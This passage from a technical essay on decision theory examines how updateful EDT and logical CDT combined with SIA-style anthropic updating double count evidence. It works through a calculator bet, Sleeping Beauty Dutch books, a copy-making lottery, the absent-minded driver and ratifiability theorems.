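Only the second sum predicts how the copies will do on average. Imagine 1,000 copies get this offer for each of 100 statements, half of them true. Every copy that accepts thinks the bet is good for the group. For the 50 true statements, 990 copies each win $1 per statement, or $49,500 in all. For the 50 false ones, 10 copies each lose $1,000 per statement, or $500,000 in all.

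To find the error, replace the $1,000 with a loss of L dollars. The updateful EDT agent accepts as long as

0.99 × 0.99 > 0.01 × 0.01 × L,

that is, as long as L is below 9,801. Risking that much to win $1 makes sense for somebody who is 9,801/9,802, or about 99.99%, confident. Judged by the prior, the bet is good only if 0.5 × 0.99 > 0.5 × 0.01 × L, which puts the limit at 99 and the confidence at 99%.

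The calculator is 99 times as likely to display "true" if X is true as if X is false. The number 9,801 is 99 squared because the agent uses this same fact twice, first when it revises its probability for X and again when it counts the copies whose bets match its own, since 99 times as many copies see "true" if X is true. In Beauty's case the size of the population is uncertain, but here there are N copies whether X is true or false, so double counting does not require that uncertainty.

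### What the result depends on

The argument assumes that the agent has impartial values, has many copies, treats uncertainty about mathematics like any other uncertainty, and revises its beliefs before it compares acts.

A selfish agent doesn't care about its copies' winnings, so accepting is worth −$9.01 to it, as it was for the lone agent, and the limit on L is 99. But a selfish agent needs to update, because if it kept its probability for X at 50%, it would risk no more than $1 to win $1, and the calculator would be useless to it. So the belief that produces good bets depends on whom the agent cares about, which *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* calls a strange way to settle what to believe.

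The number of copies determines the size of the error. An agent that sees "true" counts itself, plus an expected 0.99(N − 1) others if X is true or 0.01(N − 1) others if X is false. The most it will risk to win $1 is therefore

99 × [1 + 0.99(N − 1)] / [1 + 0.01(N − 1)] dollars.

| Copies, including the agent | Most the EDT agent will risk to win $1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | $99 |
| 2 | $195 |
| 11 | $981 |
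| 101 | $4,950 |
| Very many | Almost $9,801 |

The ex ante limit is $99 in every row. With just one copy besides itself, the agent already risks nearly twice as much as it should. Christiano takes the bottom row seriously because the universe may well be large enough to contain many copies of each of us, particularly if quantum mechanics describes many branching worlds, as some physicists think. The result also requires the calculators to err independently. If one design fault made them all err together, either every copy would see "true" or none would. The agent would then count N copies whether X was true or false, and the limit would return to $99.

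The third assumption lets the agent give X a prior of 50% and then reason about a world where X is false, even though that world is impossible if X is true. An agent that refused to do this could not do either calculation. A bet on an unknown constant of physics would work just as well as one on mathematics, because all the copies would still be betting on the same fact. If each copy bet on a separate coin toss instead, about 99% of the copies that saw "heads" would be right however the agent's own coin had landed. The agent would then learn nothing more about its bet from the number of copies, and the limit would again be $99.

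An agent that drops the last assumption keeps its probability at 50%, so the evidence affects its valuation only through the number of copies. It values the original bet at −4.5N dollars and refuses it. Minimal-reference-class updating has the same effect here, since in a large universe some copy sees "true" whether or not X is true. Physical CDT also avoids the error, because it updates but counts only the payoff from the agent's own bet.

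### The copies that saw "false"

Some defenders of updating think the mistake is in the list of copies. An agent who sees "true" and bets on X seems to be in the same position as one who sees "false" and bets against X. Suppose that every copy gets a bet on whatever its own calculator displays, and that your choice is evidence about all of them. If X is true, 0.99N copies win $1 and 0.01N copies lose $1,000. If X is false, exactly the same happens, with the groups reversed. Accepting is therefore worth

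0.99N − 0.01N × 1,000 = −9.01N dollars

whatever probability you give X. You refuse, and the limit on L is 99, as it should be.

The arithmetic is correct and removes the error for this version of the bet, but only because the copies that saw "false" are offered a matching bet. If the bookmaker approaches only the copies that saw "true", the agent again counts 0.99N winners against 0.01N losers.

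It also depends on the two groups being in matching positions, which they are only because the prior was 50%. Suppose you had started at 90%. The ex ante limit after seeing "true" would be $891, so risking $1,000 would still be a mistake. But a copy that saw "false" would have evidence that conflicts with the prior, and could reasonably risk no more than $11 on X being false. Your willingness to risk $1,000 is poor evidence that this copy would do the same. If you leave such copies out of the calculation, EDT recommends risking up to 891 × 99 = $88,209.

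A more serious problem is that counting copies with different but matching evidence can create a double count where there was none. For example, suppose Y and Z are unrelated mathematical statements, each with a probability of 50%. Half of your copies try to prove Y and the other half try to prove Z. Each copy succeeds if its statement is true, and none has time to try both. You prove Y, which raises the probability that both statements are true from 25% to 50%. You can now take a bet that wins $1 if both are true and loses $1.50 otherwise.

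If you count only the copies that proved Y, there are N/2 of them whether or not Z is true, and accepting is worth

0.5 × N/2 × 1 − 0.5 × N/2 × 1.50 = −0.125N dollars.

You refuse, which is right. Now count the copies that proved Z as well, because their position mirrors yours. If both statements are true, all N copies have a proof and win. If Z is false, only the N/2 that worked on Y have one. Accepting now seems to be worth

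0.5 × N × 1 − 0.5 × N/2 × 1.50 = +0.125N dollars,

so you accept. By the prior, the policy of betting after any proof is worth 0.25 × N − 0.5 × N/2 × 1.50 = −0.125N dollars. Your proof made it more likely that both statements were true, and you then treated the larger number of successful provers in that case as a further reason to bet.

Conitzer (2017) turned this pattern into a Dutch book in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*. His version has two Beauties who bet from a joint account. One can wake only in a white room and the other only in a black room, and coin tosses determine whether one room or both will exist. Each Beauty assumes the other would choose as she does, because their situations are symmetrical. Conitzer argues that EDT agents accept the losing bets whether they are *halfers*, who give heads 1/2 in the original Sleeping Beauty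 problem, or *thirders*, who give it 1/3.

So an agent that wants to use the "false" copies to correct its bets needs a rule for when to include copies with different evidence. Including them helps in the calculator case and hurts in the proofs case, but the rule "include them if their situation mirrors mine" gives the same instruction in both.

### Beauty's sure loss

The original Sleeping Beauty problem has no counterpart to the copies that saw "false". If the coin lands heads, Beauty sleeps through Tuesday, so she makes no choice then that could balance her other choices. The problem also doesn't require impartial values, since the same person receives the payoffs from both awakenings.

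Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, uses this case to build a Dutch book against a Beauty who follows EDT and gives heads a probability of 1/3, as SIA does. On Sunday she can take a bet that wins $(15 + 2ε) on heads and loses $(15 − ε) on tails, where ε is a small amount added to make each bet attractive. At every awakening she can take a bet that loses $(20 − ε) on heads and wins $(5 + ε) on tails. With ε at 30 cents, her results are:

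| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | +$15.60 | −$14.70 |
| Monday's bet | −$19.70 | +$5.30 |
| Tuesday's bet | None (she is asleep) | +$5.30 |
| Total | −$4.10 | −$4.10 |

On Sunday she gives heads 1/2, so the first bet is worth 0.5 × 15.60 − 0.5 × 14.70 = $0.45, and she takes it. When she wakes, she gives tails 2/3. She also knows that if the coin landed tails she will take the same bet on the other day, so she credits her choice with $10.60 on tails. The waking bet is then worth

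1/3 × (−19.70) + 2/3 × 10.60 = $0.50,

and she takes that too. In general its value to her is 5ε/3 (the 3ε printed in the thesis is a slip that makes no difference to the argument), and her loss is $(5 − 3ε) however the coin lands.

The waking bet risks about $20 to win $5, the same 4 to 1 odds as in the first section and twice the ex ante limit of 2 to 1.

A Dutch book is a fair test only if the agent knows how the bookmaker will offer the bets. Briggs rejects an earlier Dutch book against thirders, by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, because it breaks this rule. Its waking bet won about $10 on tails and produced a sure loss only if the bookmaker offered it on Monday alone. If the bookmaker offered it at both awakenings, Beauty would make about $5 on tails. A Beauty who knew the bet was offered only on Monday would infer from the offer that it was Monday, return her credence in heads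 to 1/2 and refuse. Briggs's version avoids this problem because Beauty can take the bet every time she wakes. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock had suggested ensuring this by having the bookmaker sleep and wake on the same schedule as Beauty, and so never know more than she does.

The two examples have the same structure. Let N(w) again be the number of instances with the agent's evidence in world w, and let b(w) be what the bet pays each of them there. If the agent counts the payoff to every instance, a policy of accepting is good ex ante when

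Σ P(w) · N(w) · b(w) > 0.

An agent that follows EDT with SIA multiplies by N(w) to get its beliefs and again to get its payoffs, so it accepts when

Σ P(w) · N(w)² · b(w) > 0.

The gap between the two rules grows quickly with the number of awakenings. If the experimenters woke Beauty ten times on tails, she could safely offer odds of 10 to 1, but under the second rule she would offer 100 to 1.

Briggs proves that an agent who bets by the first rule is safe from Dutch books, provided it has coherent beliefs about the world and updates them in the standard way. To show this, Briggs compares the agent with an imaginary one who bets only once in each world, at stakes multiplied by the expected number of awakenings. Any Dutch book against the real agent could be turned into one against the imaginary agent. But the imaginary agent is an ordinary bettor, and Paul Teller had already shown that such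 bettors are immune. An EDT agent satisfies the first rule if it keeps the probability of heads at 1/2, and a physical CDT agent satisfies it if it gives heads 1/3. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues pair the theories with beliefs in the same way in their work on games with forgetful players. Under this pairing, EDT with SIA is the mismatched combination.

Beauty can avoid the loss if somebody lets her commit on Sunday to refusing the waking bet. Otherwise, she foresees the loss and still takes the bet when she wakes.

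### Buying a ticket and copying the winner

In both examples the agent takes the number of copies as given. It can do worse if it is able to make copies itself.

Suppose you have $10 and care only about how much money a certain charity receives. You could give the $10 now, or you could spend it on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100. The ticket would bring the charity an average of $1, so you should give the money directly. But suppose you also have a cheap way of making up to 1,000 copies of yourself in any state of mind you choose. Under a policy called "buy and copy", you buy the ticket. If it loses, you do nothing more. If it wins, you give the $100 to the charity and then make 1,000 copies of yourself in exactly your current state of mind, wondering whether to adopt this policy.

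If you adopt it and the ticket loses, one observer ever has your present evidence. If the ticket wins, 1,001 do. SIA therefore gives winning a probability of

(0.01 × 1,001) / (0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99 × 1) = 10.01 / 11 = 0.91.

The EDT agent values the policy at 0.91 × $100 = $91, compares this with the $10 it could give directly, and buys the ticket. It reasons that it can't tell whether it is the original or a copy, and that if it is a copy, the ticket has already won. Far fewer than 1,000 copies would lead it to the same conclusion. With ten copies, the probability of winning is 0.11/1.10 = 10%, so the ticket is worth exactly $10, and with more than ten the agent prefers to buy.

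The extra copies don't benefit the charity, which still gets $100 in one case out of a hundred and nothing in the other 99.

The lottery prize is paid once however many copies there are, so N(w) should not appear in the agent's sum, but SIA includes it once. Strictly speaking, the agent doesn't count anything twice, but it still has one factor of N(w) too many, as in the calculator and Beauty cases, where N(w) should appear once and the agent includes it twice. The error is hardest to excuse in the lottery. The bettor with the calculator at least had good evidence for X and overestimated its importance. The lottery player has no evidence that its ticket is a good one, but arranges for many observers like itself to exist after a win and then treats its own existence as a sign that it has won. Under minimal-reference-class updating, at least one observer has the agent's evidence whether the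 ticket wins or loses, so the chance of winning stays at 1% and the agent gives its $10 to the charity.

### Learning to overbet

An agent can end up betting this way without reasoning explicitly about copies. Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by making actions followed by high reward more frequent. In a hypothetical setup, N identical learners make the same random choices when they experiment, and each is rewarded according to the group's total winnings, which is a rough way to give them impartial values. They face the calculator bet repeatedly, with new statements. In each round, chance decides whether the offer goes to those who saw "true" or to those who saw "false", never to both.

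When the calculators that prompted the offers are right, 0.99N learners take the bet, the group wins $0.99N, and each of these learners is encouraged to bet by that amount. When the calculators are wrong, 0.01N learners take the bet, the group loses $10N, and each of these learners is discouraged by that amount. The total encouragement across learners is 0.98N² in a winning round, and the total discouragement is 0.1N² in a losing one. Winning and losing rounds are equally common, so the learners should come to accept the bet, even though the group loses an average of about $4.5N per round. Most of the learners are absent when the group loses, so they learn nothing from those rounds.

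## Do causal theories with logical effects count it twice as well?

An updateful EDT agent double counts because it revises its beliefs and then also credits its choice with the bets of everyone who chooses as it does. A physical CDT agent revises its beliefs in the same way, but credits its choice only with what the choice physically causes. Logical CDT is closer to EDT here, because an agent that intervenes on its procedure's output changes what every copy does. This gives us reason to suspect that logical CDT double counts too, and it does so in the calculator bet.

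### The calculator bet

In that bet, a calculator that errs 1% of the time displays "true", and you can win $1 if X is true or lose $1,000 if X is false. You care about the total winnings of all N copies.

Under physical CDT, let k be the amount you expect the other copies to win or lose between them. Your act doesn't cause any of theirs, so k is the same whatever you do. Refusing is worth k, and accepting is worth

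k + 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = k − $9.01,

so you refuse, however many copies there are. The most you would risk to win $1 is $99, which is also the ex ante limit.

An agent who follows logical CDT draws a graph in which each calculator's display has one arrow from X and another from that calculator's random faults. The decision procedure has two outputs that matter, one for the input "my calculator displays 'true'" and one for the input "my calculator displays 'false'". Each copy's display determines which output controls its act. Since yours displays "true", you set the output for that input to "accept". Every copy that sees "true" then accepts as well, while the copies that see "false" do whatever they were going to do. If X is true, your choice wins $1 for each of 0.99N copies. If X is false, it loses $1,000 for each of 0.01N copies. Your probability for X is 99%, so accepting is worth

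0.99 × 0.99N − 0.01 × 10N = 0.88N dollars.

This is EDT's figure, and the limit is again $9,801.

The two theories can differ only when an act is correlated with something that is not downstream of the output node D, as smoking is correlated with the gene. In the calculator bet, your choice is evidence only about what the other copies that see "true" will do, and their acts are downstream of D. Conditioning on your act therefore gives every outcome the same probability as intervening on D does, so the two theories agree.

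A reader asked whether Christiano's example applies equally to an updateful theory with logical counterfactuals. The reply was that the example counts against updating in every theory except ordinary CDT, which has to update to behave sensibly in everyday cases. *Operationalizing FDT* also concludes that FDT has the problem "by default", because it too credits one decision with the acts of many agents. The post omits its analysis, but the sum above supports the conclusion. The post leaves open a remote possibility that FDT has some elegant way out, but offers none.

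The conclusion holds for an agent that acts on revised beliefs. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's own formula for FDT, observations do not change the probabilities, so an agent that followed it to the letter would keep X at 50% and refuse the bet:

| Theory | Probability of X | Bets credited to the choice | Value of accepting | Most it will risk to win $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical CDT, updateful | 99% | Its own | −$9.01 | $99 |
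| EDT, updateful | 99% | All copies that see "true" | $0.88N | $9,801 |
| Logical CDT, updateful | 99% | All copies that see "true" | $0.88N | $9,801 |
| Logical CDT, using the prior | 50% | All copies that see "true" | −$4.5N | $99 |

An agent bets correctly if it updates and credits itself with one bet, or if it keeps its prior and credits itself with all of them. This is true whether its decision theory is causal or evidential. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that betting results are a poor guide to what an agent should believe, and someone who accepts that argument could use it to defend updateful logical CDT too.

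### Forgetting does not help

Some versions of the logical intervention make the agent forget whatever it has observed downstream of D, which is why the agent pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. Here the agent has nothing to forget, because the calculator's display depends only on X and on the machine's faults, and neither would change if the procedure returned something else. The agent still gives X a probability of 99%, and the bet is worth 0.88N dollars under all four versions of the intervention.

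Forgetting may do better with the lottery from the last section, where an agent plans to make 1,000 copies of itself if its ticket wins. A physical CDT agent has no reason to follow this plan. If it is the original, buying the ticket brings the charity $1 on average, compared with $10 from giving directly, and if it is a copy, its choice comes too late to bring the charity anything. A logical CDT agent that keeps all its evidence values the plan at $91, as an EDT agent does. But the extra copies exist only because of the plan, so the number of observers with the agent's evidence is downstream of D. If forgetting includes ignoring that number, the chance of winning returns to 1% and the agent gives its $10 to the charity. *Operationalizing FDT* does not discuss the case, and it is unclear whether the rule covers an observation like "I have my present evidence". Even if it does, the rule removes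 only the errors that an agent creates by its own choice, and the error in the calculator bet isn't one of them.

### Beauty's bets

Sleeping Beauty's two awakenings give the procedure exactly the same input, so logical CDT treats them as it treats the copies. Suppose again that at each awakening Beauty can win $1 if the coin landed tails, at the risk of losing L dollars if it landed heads. She follows SIA and gives tails 2/3. Under physical CDT, the bet at any other awakening is a constant that makes no difference, so she accepts when

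2/3 × 1 > 1/3 × L,

that is, when L is below 2, the ex ante limit. Under logical CDT she sets the output for both awakenings at once and accepts when

2/3 × 2 > 1/3 × L,

so she will risk almost $4. These are the same 4 to 1 odds at which an EDT agent bets. The number of times she wakes depends on the coin and not on her procedure, so forgetting is no help here either.

In the Dutch book that Briggs built against EDT with SIA, the waking bet loses Beauty $19.70 on heads and wins her $5.30 each time she takes it on tails. Physical CDT values it at

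1/3 × (−19.70) + 2/3 × 5.30 = −$3.03.

She refuses and is left with only Sunday's bet, which she may win or lose. Under logical CDT her choice earns $10.60 on tails, so the bet is worth $0.50 to her and she accepts. Combined with Sunday's bet, accepting loses her $4.10 however the coin lands.

She can work this out on Sunday, but it gives her no reason to refuse the first bet. If she expects to accept the waking bet whenever she wakes, then without Sunday's bet she faces an average loss of

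0.5 × 19.70 − 0.5 × 10.60 = $4.55.

Sunday's bet turns this into a certain loss of $4.10, which is an improvement.

Physical CDT is safe from this Dutch book, but not from another if Beauty keeps her credence in heads at 1/2. Briggs reverses the two bets in Hitchcock's Dutch book. On Sunday Beauty can take a bet that loses $14.40 on heads and wins $15.30 on tails, and at each awakening one that wins $10.30 on heads and loses $9.70 on tails. A halfer who follows physical CDT values the waking bet at half of $10.30 minus half of $9.70, or $0.30. She takes both bets and again loses $4.10 either way. A halfer who follows EDT or logical CDT counts two losses on tails, values the waking bet at −$4.55 and refuses it. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), which defends the halfer position, concludes that CDT does not suit the problem. A thirder could likewise use Hitchcock's bets to argue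 that EDT does not suit it, so neither Dutch book settles what Beauty should believe unless she has already chosen a decision theory.

### Learning by proof

The calculator's display is an ordinary observation, even though it concerns a mathematical fact. An agent can also double count when it learns mathematics by reasoning, as in Finnveden's example from the last section, where half of the copies try to prove Y and half try to prove Z. The example is clearest in terms of odds.

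Once you have proved Y, you should risk no more than $1 to win $1 on both statements being true. If you count every successful prover, there are twice as many winners when you are right as losers when you are wrong, so you will risk up to $2. Judged before anybody tries a proof, a policy of betting at 2 to 1 is worth

0.25 × N × 1 − 0.5 × N/2 × 2 = −0.25N dollars,

an average loss of 25 cents per copy.

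In May 2026 Finnveden added a Dutch book, which consists of one bet before the proof and one after it. Each copy's results are:

| | Both statements true | Only this copy's statement true | This copy's statement false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet before the proof | −$1.00 | +$1.10 | $0 |
| Bet after the proof | +$0.70 | −$1.20 | No bet |
| Total | −$0.30 | −$0.10 | $0 |

The first bet is worth 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.25 × 1.00 = $0.025 to each copy, so all of them take it. After the proof, a copy that counted only its own winnings would value the second bet at 0.5 × 0.70 − 0.5 × 1.20 = −$0.25 and refuse. A copy that counts every successful prover values it at

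0.5 × N × 0.70 − 0.5 × N/2 × 1.20 = +0.05N dollars

and accepts. Strictly speaking, this is not yet a sure loss, because a copy whose statement is false breaks even. The bookmaker can fix that by charging each copy one cent to take the first bet, which it would gladly pay.

### The white room and the black room

Conitzer's Dutch book against two Beauties with a joint account has nearly the same structure. Call the one who can wake only in a white room White, and the other Black. They can't communicate, and the bets, in arbitrary units of money, are:

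| | White room only | Both rooms | Black room only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Sunday's bets, taken together | +22 | −20 | +22 |
| White's waking bet | −24 | +9 | No bet |
| Black's waking bet | No bet | +9 | −24 |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Sunday's bets are worth 0.5 × 22 − 0.5 × 20 = +1, so the Beauties take them. When White wakes, she can rule out the case with only a black room, which leaves a probability of 2/3 that both rooms exist. If she follows EDT and assumes that Black would choose as she does, accepting is worth

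2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = +4.

White accepts, Black reasons the same way, and the account loses 2 in every case. Under physical CDT, White counts only her own bet, which has an expected value of 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2, so she refuses.

Changing the anthropic rule would not help White. No Beauty wakes more than once in any of the three cases, so SIA and minimal-reference-class updating both give 2/3. Briggs's proof that halfers who follow EDT are safe does not apply either. It assumes an agent has the same information every time she wakes, but here one Beauty sees white walls and the other sees black.

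White's mistake is easier to see if we split her +4 into −2 from her own bet and 2/3 × 9 = +6 from Black's. Judged on Sunday, a bet in the black room is worth 0.5 × 9 − 0.25 × 24 = −1.5. It looks good to White because seeing white walls rules out the only case in which it loses. Conitzer describes this as a biased selection of the occasions on which someone is in a black room. The same bias arises with the proofs. Once you have proved Y, anyone who has proved Z is bound to win, because both statements must be true. The copies that would have proved Z and lost are in worlds where Y is false, which your proof has ruled out.

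Conitzer's first version of the case has one Beauty, who wakes on two days with her memory erased in between and receives no bet if her room is grey. The sure loss also arises in the version with two people, so memory loss is not the cause. Conitzer admits that a sure loss to a pair is weaker evidence of irrationality than a sure loss to one person, since rational players can do badly as a group in a prisoner's dilemma. But unlike those players, White and Black want exactly the same thing.

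### One input or two?

An EDT agent's choice depends on how strongly accepting in the white room suggests that Black accepts too. If White's accepting rather than refusing raises the probability that Black accepts by d, then accepting is worth −2 + 6d compared with refusing, so White accepts whenever d is above 1/3. Conitzer thinks it would be unreasonable to deny that there is any connection. If you see Kim being kind to somebody on her left, you expect her to be kind to people on her right too, unless you know of some difference between the two sides.

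Under logical CDT, White's choice depends on how we describe the decision procedure. Suppose "I am in a white room" and "I am in a black room" are two inputs, each with its own output. If White sets the output for white rooms to "accept", the output for black rooms doesn't change, because it isn't downstream. The two outputs may be very similar because the same way of thinking is upstream of both, but the intervention cuts the arrow from that way of thinking to the output for white rooms. White therefore expects the same from Black's bet whether she accepts or refuses. Accepting only adds the −2 from her own bet, so she refuses.

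The proofs work the same way. If "I have proved Y" and "I have proved Z" are separate inputs, your choice moves only the N/2 copies that proved Y. The second bet in Finnveden's Dutch book is then worth

0.5 × N/2 × 0.70 − 0.5 × N/2 × 1.20 = −0.125N dollars,

and you refuse it. So an updateful logical CDT agent can escape two Dutch books that catch an EDT agent, as long as its version of the intervention cuts the arrows into D. If it leaves those arrows in place, as one of the versions in *Operationalizing FDT* does, its choice remains evidence about the other output, and it can fall for both.

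Now suppose the procedure doesn't take the room's color as input. Its only input is "I am in a colored room with this bet in front of me", and its only output controls both Beauties. Setting that output to "accept" is worth +4, so White takes the losing bet. Similarly, a procedure whose input is "I have proved the statement I was working on" leads every successful prover to bet at up to 2 to 1.

Conitzer imagines a neurological examination to show when EDT should connect the two rooms. Its results would also help us choose between the one-input and two-input descriptions. If separate parts of Beauty's brain made her decisions in white rooms and in black rooms, we would have good reason to speak of two inputs. If color had no influence on the part that makes decisions, one input would be the better description. An agent that is unsure can give the one-input description a probability s. Accepting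 is then worth −2 + 6s, so White should refuse only if s is below 1/3.

Examining the procedure would leave many cases unsettled. Suppose White notices the color of the walls, decides that it is irrelevant and thinks no more about it. Her procedure as a whole received "white" as an input, but the part that weighed the bet did not. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula supports the strict description, which counts the color as an input, and the correct bet. On that description, however, even a twin who disagrees with you only about tomorrow's weather has a different input, so you lose your reason to cooperate with her. The strict description also does not help with the calculator bet or the original Sleeping Beauty problem, where the copies or awakenings have exactly the same input however finely we describe it.

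### Proofs and instruments

Finnveden thinks these examples make a weaker case against updating on mathematical reasoning than the calculator bet makes against updating on observations. First, the proofs case requires the agent to see itself as choosing for people who have proved something else, while in the calculator bet it only has to choose for copies that have seen exactly the same thing. Second, the proofs case requires an unusual bet on two statements, where the agent has proved one and its counterparts have been working on the other. The calculator bet involves unreliable evidence about a mathematical fact, which is far more common.

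Finnveden also sees no way to extend the lottery argument to logical updates. Unlike the lottery player's evidence, a proof raises a statement's probability by ruling out the alternative, no matter how many people have the proof. Making copies of the prover afterwards therefore doesn't raise the probability further.

An infallible proof also prevents double counting for the statement it proves. Suppose all N copies try to prove Y. If Y is true they all succeed, and if it is false none do. After the proof, Y has a probability of 1. The second count would multiply the bettors' losses if Y were false, but the agent has already ruled that out.

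However, the line between reasoning and observation is not sharp. A reader of the example pointed out that Y and Z could be claims about two cosmological constants, with each half of the copies running a decisive experiment on one of them. The arithmetic would be the same, because the error comes from which agents you count as choosing with you, however you got your knowledge. Mental arithmetic can also resemble observation. If each copy works out in its head whether 139926 is a quadratic residue, and each independently makes a mistake 1% of the time, then 0.99N copies answer "true" if X is true and 0.01N do if it is false. An agent that updates on its own answer, and also counts every copy that got the same answer as choosing with it, will again risk up to $9,801 to win $1.

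## Which way of updating suits which decision theory?

In the calculator bet and in Beauty's bets, physical CDT gets the right answer with SIA, while EDT and logical CDT get the right answer without it. These bets are simple because the copies' winnings add up. In many other problems, the value of one instance's action depends on what the others do. Game theorists were proving results about such problems more than a decade before *Timeless Decision Theory*. Their results support using SIA with physical CDT and omitting it with EDT and logical CDT, but they guarantee less for physical CDT.

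### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he must spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other.

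Planning to exit would get him 0 and planning to continue would get him 1, so he plans to continue. But when he reaches an exit, he reasons that he is equally likely to be at either one, since his plan takes him past both. Exiting now seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. So he wants to change his plan, even though he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit and his preferences are the same.

He can do better by choosing at random. Suppose he continues with probability c at each exit, independently of anything he did earlier. In the bar, this policy is worth

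W(c) = (1 − c) × 0 + c(1 − c) × 4 + c² × 1 = 4c − 3c².

The best value of c is 2/3, so he should exit a third of the time, which is worth 4/3.

Will he still want to follow this policy on the road? He always reaches the first exit, and he reaches the second on 2/3 of his trips. If he made the trip many times, 3/5 of his arrivals at an exit would be at the first. These are the probabilities that SIA gives if we count each arrival as an observer. (Game theorists call the same rule generalized thirding.)

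Under physical CDT, he takes what he does at any other exit as given. Exiting now is worth

3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.

Continuing is worth 1 if he is at the second exit. If he is at the first, it leaves him with a 1/3 chance of getting home and a 2/3 chance of the motel, which is worth 2. Overall, continuing is worth

3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

The two acts are equally good, so he has no reason to abandon the policy he chose in the bar.

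Now suppose he forms beliefs the same way but assumes that whatever policy he adopts now will also govern any later exit. Piccione and Rubinstein show that the only policy he would then stick to is exiting with probability 5/9. Evaluated from the bar, this policy has an expected payoff of only 32/27, or about 1.19.

We can find his error by looking at what happens when c rises slightly. Continuing instead of exiting gains him 4 − 3c at the first exit. At the second it loses him 3, but he gets there only with probability c, so the effect there is −3c. The best policy makes the sum of these effects zero:

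(4 − 3c) − 3c = 0, or c = 2/3.

The driver who thinks he is choosing for later exits as well counts the −3c twice, once because he may be at the first exit, choosing for the second as well, and once because he may already be at the second. He therefore solves 4 − 9c = 0 and continues with probability 4/9.

Piccione and Rubinstein found both assumptions about the later exit appealing, but neither universally valid. They were sure that committing to the best policy in the bar is right, but had no firm view on how to resolve the paradox. They also suggested that ordinary expected utility may not apply here. Savage's theory of choice assumes that the state of the world does not depend on the agent's acts, but whether the driver is at the second exit depends on what he did at the first.

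### Why physical CDT endorses the best policy

The driver's indifference is an instance of a general result. A policy is *ratifiable* if an agent who expects to follow it sees no better act. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable for an agent who follows physical CDT and has SIA beliefs.

The theorem applies to agents without memory, who choose based on what they currently observe. All instances that observe the same thing use the same policy, and each randomizes independently. All instances must also want the same outcome, and the policy may affect the rest of the problem only through what the instances do.

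The proof is easiest to follow with two acts, A and B, and a single observation. Let p be the probability with which the agent chooses A. For each instance i, let r_i be the probability that the instance exists and makes a choice. Let d_i be the causal advantage of A at that instance, which is how much better A would be than B if every other instance kept to the policy.

If only instance i chose A slightly more often, ex ante utility would change at a rate of r_i · d_i. A change in p affects all the instances, so ex ante utility W changes at a rate of

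W′(p) = Σ r_i · d_i.

Now consider an agent who is about to choose and does not know which instance it is. Let R be the sum of all the r_i, which is the expected number of choices. SIA gives the agent a probability of r_i / R that it is instance i. Under physical CDT, the advantage of A over B is therefore

Σ (r_i / R) · d_i = W′(p) / R.

Since R is positive, the advantage of A has the same sign as the slope of ex ante utility. If the best policy mixes the two acts, the slope at that policy is zero, so both acts are equally good. If the best policy always chooses A, the slope cannot be negative, so A is at least as good as B. The agent gains nothing by deviating in either case. For the driver, the values of r_i are 1 and 2/3 and the advantages of continuing are 2 and −3, so the weighted sum is 1 × 2 + 2/3 × (−3) = 0.

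The proof depends on SIA. Suppose the driver instead used minimal-reference-class updating, which divides the probability of each possible trip equally among the exits the trip reaches. He would then be 2/3 sure that he is at the first exit. Exiting would be worth 1/3 × 4 = 4/3 and continuing 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3, so he would drive on, although his plan was to randomize.

The sum above also gives an exact test of whether a policy is ratifiable. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) showed that a policy is ratifiable under physical CDT and SIA if and only if no small shift towards any act raises ex ante utility at a positive rate. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates this result. Bad policies can also pass the test because it covers only small changes.

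If the driver's payoffs are changed to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for the motel, he should continue past both exits. But if he plans always to exit, he is certain on reaching an exit that it is the first. He also believes that if he continued, he would leave at the second exit and get 0. So he exits and gets 1. If he planned always to continue, he would have no reason to change that plan either, and physical CDT gives him no basis for choosing which of the two plans to start with.

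In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) extended this approach to games with several players and proved that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium. A stable policy for a set of agents therefore always exists in these games, but it may not be a good one.

### Three copies and a button

A game with three copies of one agent shows how much the gap between a stable policy and the best one can cost. The copies sit in separate rooms, each with a button. Each press costs the group $1, and the group wins $5 if at least two copies press. All three care only about the group's total, which depends on the number of presses:

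| Presses | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's total | $0 | −$1 | $3 | $2 |

If every copy presses with probability P, the expected total is

W(P) = −3P(1 − P)² + 9P²(1 − P) + 2P³ = −3P + 15P² − 10P³.

This is highest at P = 0.8873, where it is $2.162. That is slightly better than having everybody press, because sometimes just one copy refrains and saves the group a dollar.

Suppose a physical CDT agent expects the other two copies to press with this probability. The chance that both press is 0.7873, the chance that exactly one does is 0.2, and the chance that neither does is 0.0127. Pressing is then worth

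0.7873 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 − 0.0127 × 1 = $2.162,

and not pressing is worth

0.7873 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = $2.162.

The agent is indifferent, as the theorem says it must be, and every probability of pressing looks equally good to it.

Nobody pressing is also stable. If the others never press, the agent would lose the group $1 by pressing, so it refrains. This policy is more robust than the best one, because the agent would still refrain if it thought each of the others had an 11% chance of pressing. Under the best policy, P = 0.8873, the agent has no reason to press with that probability rather than any other.

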